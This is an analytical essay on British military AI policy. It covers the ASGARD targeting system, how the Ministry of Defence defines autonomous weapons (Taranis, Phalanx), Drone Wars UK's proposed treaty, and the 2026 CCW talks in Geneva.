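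Speed need not have this effect. General Walker's reference to seconds or minutes described the "digital targeting chain", which may mean the time the data takes rather than the time an officer spends thinking. If software saves an hour of collating reports, the Army could give part of that hour to the person who decides. It could also assign more officers. A thousand strikes in a day leave 86 seconds for each if one officer approves them all, but more than 14 minutes if ten officers share the work around the clock. Cole has identified a serious risk, but without figures for how long officers spend on each decision, or for the share of suggestions they refuse, he hasn't shown that British officers are rubber stamps.

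The MoD describes ASGARD as support for decisions. It awarded the January 2026 contracts for "advanced digital decision-supporting capabilities", and the tender covers only the "Decide" stage of a sequence that runs from sensing to deciding to striking. That description is accurate, and it rebuts the claim that ASGARD is an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't address Cole's argument about people who approve strikes without really deciding. A system that leaves the attack to a person may also fall outside the human-involvement condition, and the five principles don't specify how carefully the officer has to look before approving a strike. Computer Weekly asked the MoD what it was doing to prevent more civilian casualties and weaker accountability, and got no reply.

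The sums involved suggest that this will become the Army's normal way of fighting. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), by the American think tank CSIS, values the framework for the 26 suppliers at £900 million. Drone Wars UK was unsure whether a figure of £180 million to £216 million covered the whole framework or each of its five lots. Five lots at £180 million come to £900 million, and £216 million is probably £180 million plus VAT.

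ASGARD is the Army's part of the Digital Targeting Web, a network that will link sensors and weapons across all the services. In a post for Drone Wars UK on 1 September 2026, Cole puts its funding at £1.8 billion up to 2030. The MoD expects to spend another £17 billion on the web and its wider digital systems over the following five years. General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the Strategic Defence Review, told MPs that AI would manage the network "supervised by clever people", and that its work would include ranking targets and allocating them to weapons.

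ASGARD could technically run without human oversight, according to an i Paper report that Cole quotes in his July 2025 Drone Wars UK post. The report said insiders did not rule this out if ethical and legal considerations changed. Without that oversight, ASGARD and its drones would together identify, select and attack targets, so the requirement for context-appropriate human involvement would clearly apply. Limits set in advance could satisfy it, and the MoD would decide whether they were tight enough. According to Drone Wars UK, by the autumn of 2026 the MoD had replaced its AI Ethics Advisory Panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group.

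## The definition of autonomous weapons and the refusal of a treaty

In Annex C of *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". The scope of this pledge depends on what "fully autonomous" means. If the phrase covers any weapon that can find and attack targets by itself, Britain has owned some for decades. If it covers only a machine that understands orders as an officer would, the MoD gave up almost nothing when it first made the pledge, because nobody could build such a machine. The government has declined to adopt a definition partly because one could determine which weapons a treaty would cover.

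### The old definition and the Taranis drone

Before 2022 the MoD defined autonomous weapons very narrowly. In its 2017 doctrine on drones, it described fully autonomous weapons as machines with "the ability to understand higher-level intent" that could choose a course of action without human oversight. It added that none existed or was likely to soon. Other definitions were much broader. Christian Enemark points out in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* that since 2012 the United States has defined them as any weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and asked for a new one by the end of the year. Ministers replied that they had no plans to change it.

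That November, Burt (2018) argued in *Off the Leash* that the definition let the MoD deny work it was funding. His main example was Taranis, an experimental stealth drone developed by BAE Systems. The programme cost over £200 million, and the MoD paid half. During trials in autonomous mode, Taranis had to find a target inside a test range, and it plotted its own route within limits set in the mission plan. BAE's publicity material described a person verifying each target. But the company's programme manager told a newspaper that the rules requiring a human decision "could change", and the project allowed for the possibility that Britain would one day want a drone that could strike unaided. The MoD itself had called Taranis "fully autonomous", although the drone could not have met the MoD's own definition of that term.

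Burt also found that the MoD's research laboratory had funded smaller projects, including technology for one drone to hand a target over to another and a system that let a single operator run four missions at once. Imperial College London withheld the titles of three projects worth over £1.1 million after the laboratory advised that the titles were sensitive.

None of this proves that the MoD was secretly building an autonomous weapon. Taranis was a demonstrator, and Burt's survey of universities included work on landing drones on ships, which an unarmed aircraft would also need. He says only that the research "would contribute to" such weapons. His criticism of the definition is stronger. Even if Taranis had found a target and bombed it without anyone's approval, the MoD could still have said that it had no autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 had made the same point that July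 in *Shifting definitions* (2018), writing that such statements could "appear progressive" without restricting anything Britain was likely to develop.

### What the 2022 policy put in its place

The MoD dropped the reference to higher-level intent in 2022, to the campaigners' relief, but it didn't write a new definition. In Annex C it says that AI could lead to weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement", calls this unacceptable, and then makes its pledge. Together, these sentences suggest that a weapon is fully autonomous when people are less involved than they should be.

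The new wording is better than the old because it concerns what people do rather than how intelligent the machine is, so a weapon that someone could actually build might fail the test. But the MoD also decides how much human involvement is appropriate, so in effect it has promised not to develop weapons that it considers inappropriate.

In December 2023 a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, concluded that the lack of an operational definition made it harder for Britain to form policy and take part in international talks. It proposed calling weapons "fully" autonomous if they can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force on their own after someone switches them on, and "partially" autonomous if they have some decision-making autonomy in those functions.

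In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the government refused to adopt an official definition. It said that people in the debate tend to treat any such definition as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British defence interests at the worst possible time, with Russia at war in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's definitions described what a weapon could do and ignored the controls on it, so a weapon might be banned for its potential even if it never acted autonomously in practice.

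The second objection is a fair point about drafting. A drone with its autonomous mode permanently locked might count as "fully" autonomous under the committee's wording, but a few extra words would fix that. The first objection is weaker, because the United States has had a definition since 2012 and still opposes a treaty. Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, recommended that Britain align its definition with the American one, but warned that the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is ambiguous and possibly elastic. A clear definition of the weapon therefore doesn't guarantee a clear rule about its use.

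Article 36 gave the government some support in 2018, when it said Britain would be "prudent" not to rush into a new definition and should instead explain what human control it considers necessary in an attack. The government has not rushed into a new definition, but it has not given that explanation either.

### Phalanx under four definitions

Whether Phalanx, the warships' anti-missile gun, counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how the term is defined. According to Watts, it can reportedly track six targets at once. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without immediate human supervision.

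| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does Phalanx count in automatic mode? |
|---|---|---|
| MoD doctrine, 2017 | It understands higher-level intent and needs no human oversight | No. The MoD called it "automated" |
| MoD policy, 2022 (implied) | It attacks without context-appropriate human involvement | No, provided the MoD considers the crew's role appropriate |
| Lords committee, 2023 | Once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force unaided | Yes, "fully", if shooting down a missile is lethal force |
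| Article 36, as Burt uses it | It applies force based on a computer's processing of sensor data | Yes |

If the MoD accepted the Lords' wording, it could probably no longer say that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons. It would have to say that Britain has a few and explain why they are acceptable. The government hasn't given this as a reason for refusing, but the change would be awkward to explain. The new statement would also tell the public more than the present pledge does.

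Article 36's definition includes Phalanx without implying that it should be banned. The definition is broad because it is meant to identify which weapons need rules, and the rules then determine which of those weapons are banned. In 2024 ministers wrote as though defining a weapon meant proposing to ban it. They have some reason for suspicion, since Burt wants both the definition and the bans, but adopting a definition and banning weapons are separate decisions.

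### The treaty that Drone Wars UK wants

Burt proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, such as robot sentries. It would also ban weapons that people can't effectively control because nobody can explain how they work, they set their own goals, or they are too fast and complex. Other autonomous weapons, including air defences, would stay legal under rules for governments, manufacturers and commanders. The treaty would require meaningful human control over every weapon and make it a war crime to use a weapon without that control.

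Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has now called for much the same two bans as campaigners. He would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict or control.

Burt's second ban, on any weapon whose target profile comes from machine learning, has two problems. It would probably outlaw a missile trained on thousands of pictures to recognise tanks, however well tested, while allowing a cruder one that homes in on heat. Also, Burt's reason for the ban is that nobody can say exactly what a learned profile will match, which is a real danger in a town but much less of one in open desert or at sea.

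The other problem is how a treaty would treat air defences such as Phalanx. Burt says that their speed and complexity have made human control of them "increasingly meaningless", yet he would regulate them rather than ban them. By his own test of speed, some of them should be banned. A treaty would need an explicit exception for defence against missiles. Without one, the MoD could reasonably fear losing a gun that even the campaigners are willing to let it keep.

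### Britain's reasons for refusing

The government's main legal argument is that humanitarian law is already "effective, proven and technology-agnostic". A weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians is illegal to use on a battlefield where both are present, whatever technology it uses. By this reasoning, a treaty would ban something already illegal, and might imply that the old rules had allowed it.

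Burt replies that autonomous weapons will create situations that the people who wrote those rules never imagined, and that governments stretch general rules to suit themselves. He quotes Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law division, who said of targeted killing in 2009, "If you do something for long enough, the world will accept it." But a government willing to stretch "proportionate" could also stretch "meaningful". Specific bans are harder to stretch, though, and Britain joined a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines even though general law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks.

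Britain has also conceded part of the argument by making proposals that wouldn't be worth the effort if existing law were already clear. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons that by their nature can't be used lawfully, and it has proposed an authoritative statement of how the law applies to autonomous weapons.

The MoD expects governments to find it hard to agree on what full or partial autonomy means, and the record in Geneva supports this. Enemark writes that disagreement about autonomy in general often takes the place of discussion about which weapons governments should permit, and why. Burt proposes that governments agree on a definition while they negotiate the treaty. Most treaties get their definitions this way, so Britain doesn't need to wait for a perfect one before it starts negotiating.

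The MoD's third concern is that a treaty might hold back useful technology, or that new technology might make the treaty obsolete or easy to evade. In a 2018 statement on the talks, the UK Government opposed any ban that would "prejudice legitimate technological advances". Burt replied the same year that governments control encryption and nuclear, biological and chemical science, all of which have civilian uses, without stifling the underlying research.

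The chemical example works well, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons and lets inspectors into factories, and the chemical industry has continued to operate. Encryption is a poor example, because the United States relaxed its export controls around 2000, after strong encryption had already spread. Software is more like encryption than nerve gas, since anyone can copy it and no inspector can count it. Burt's comparison therefore shows that a treaty needn't stop research, but not that it would be hard to evade. Rules about use would stay relevant longer than rules about technology, because a limit on how long a drone may search for targets makes sense whatever software it runs.

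The MoD would prefer to build "norms of use and positive obligations", meaning shared standards for using autonomy lawfully. Proposing this alternative is probably its best argument against a treaty. Governments can agree on standards faster than on a treaty and revise them as weapons change. The United States, which would stay out of a ban, may also accept standards, and the MoD wants an arrangement that includes "all key actors".

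Burt wants Britain to uphold the guiding principles that the CCW experts have agreed, and he expects a treaty to create stronger norms. But he doubts that states keep such promises in wartime. In *Off the Leash* he points out that people first opposed aerial bombing, submarine attacks and atomic weapons on ethical grounds, but war planners came to accept all three. The history of submarine warfare also counts against treaties. In the 1930s the main naval powers, including Britain and Germany, agreed by treaty that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety, but they abandoned the rule within a few years.

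### Governments that would break a treaty

In its 2024 reply, the government warned that adversaries would use legal instruments to restrain Britain while they pursued unsafe weapons themselves. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and some of those break it. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

Cheating on a treaty on autonomous weapons would be especially easy. Burt says a technical upgrade could let weapons already in use attack without a person approving each strike. An inspector might then see no difference between a legal drone and an illegal one. Watts found that public information rarely shows whether a weapon is autonomous, because outsiders can't check what the operator does. His example is the Switchblade 300, a small exploding drone that Britain has ordered. Its operator must approve each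 strike, but officials at the manufacturer have said the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

This is a serious weakness in Burt's proposal, and he doesn't deal with it. A treaty would still be useful, though. Investigators might establish after an attack that nobody had approved it, and prosecutors could then bring charges under the war-crime provision. Arms companies in countries that had joined would lose the market for banned weapons. A treaty would also restrain Britain, whatever Russia did.

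What Britain would lose depends on the treaty's terms. If the treaty exempted missile defence, Britain would keep the weapon that the MoD uses to justify speed. It would give up drones that hunt for soldiers, and perhaps most drones that recognise vehicles through machine learning. If Russia kept those, British troops could be at a real disadvantage. Burt would presumably accept that, but a Defence Secretary has to ask how large the disadvantage would be, and neither the government nor Drone Wars UK has offered an estimate.

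### The talks in Geneva

Britain's position has softened since 2018, but less than France's. That year Burt named both countries, along with Israel, Russia and the United States, as rejecting negotiations on new law. In late 2023 Britain joined a consensus that CCW experts should draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding.

Britain has since supported the process without saying what the outcome should be. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that when ministers were asked whether they supported a treaty, they replied that Britain was working "constructively and proactively" on the experts' task. In May 2025 Britain helped to lead a joint statement that called the CCW the world's "best opportunity" for progress. In a working paper for that year's meeting, the UK Government (2025) described the talks as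 "constructive and detailed". But when 42 countries, including France and Germany, declared the draft rules ready for negotiation, Britain did not join them.

The experts finished in September 2026. A United Nations transcript records that they reached consensus on the elements, so no country blocked them. But the result falls short of Burt's treaty. A month earlier, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had listed a ban on anti-personnel systems among the issues the experts were not discussing.

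Support for a treaty has grown. In April 2023 Burt counted 87 countries in favour, 11 against and 36 undeclared. He called the 87 a majority of nations, which is true of the 134 he counted but not of the UN's 193 members. By November 2026 Stop Killer Robots put the number in favour at 130, a majority of UN members, with about a dozen against. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted only 76 that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Support in principle can also mean little if a government defines the banned weapons too narrowly, as Britain's old definition showed.

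Britain is no longer among the countries that campaigners blame most. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Lex International, which funds work on the issue, names the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations.

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the "watered-down" agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

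The outcome matches Britain's stated preferences fairly well. The talks stay in the CCW, nobody has committed to a ban, and norms of use remain possible. But the CCW works by consensus, so Britain's insistence on that forum gives Russia a veto over rules that Britain expects it to break.

States can also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did when progress there stalled. Britain joined both treaties, though Russia and the United States did not. Stop Killer Robots says that the choice of forum matters less than getting started. The MoD's condition that all key actors take part would rule out this route for autonomous weapons.
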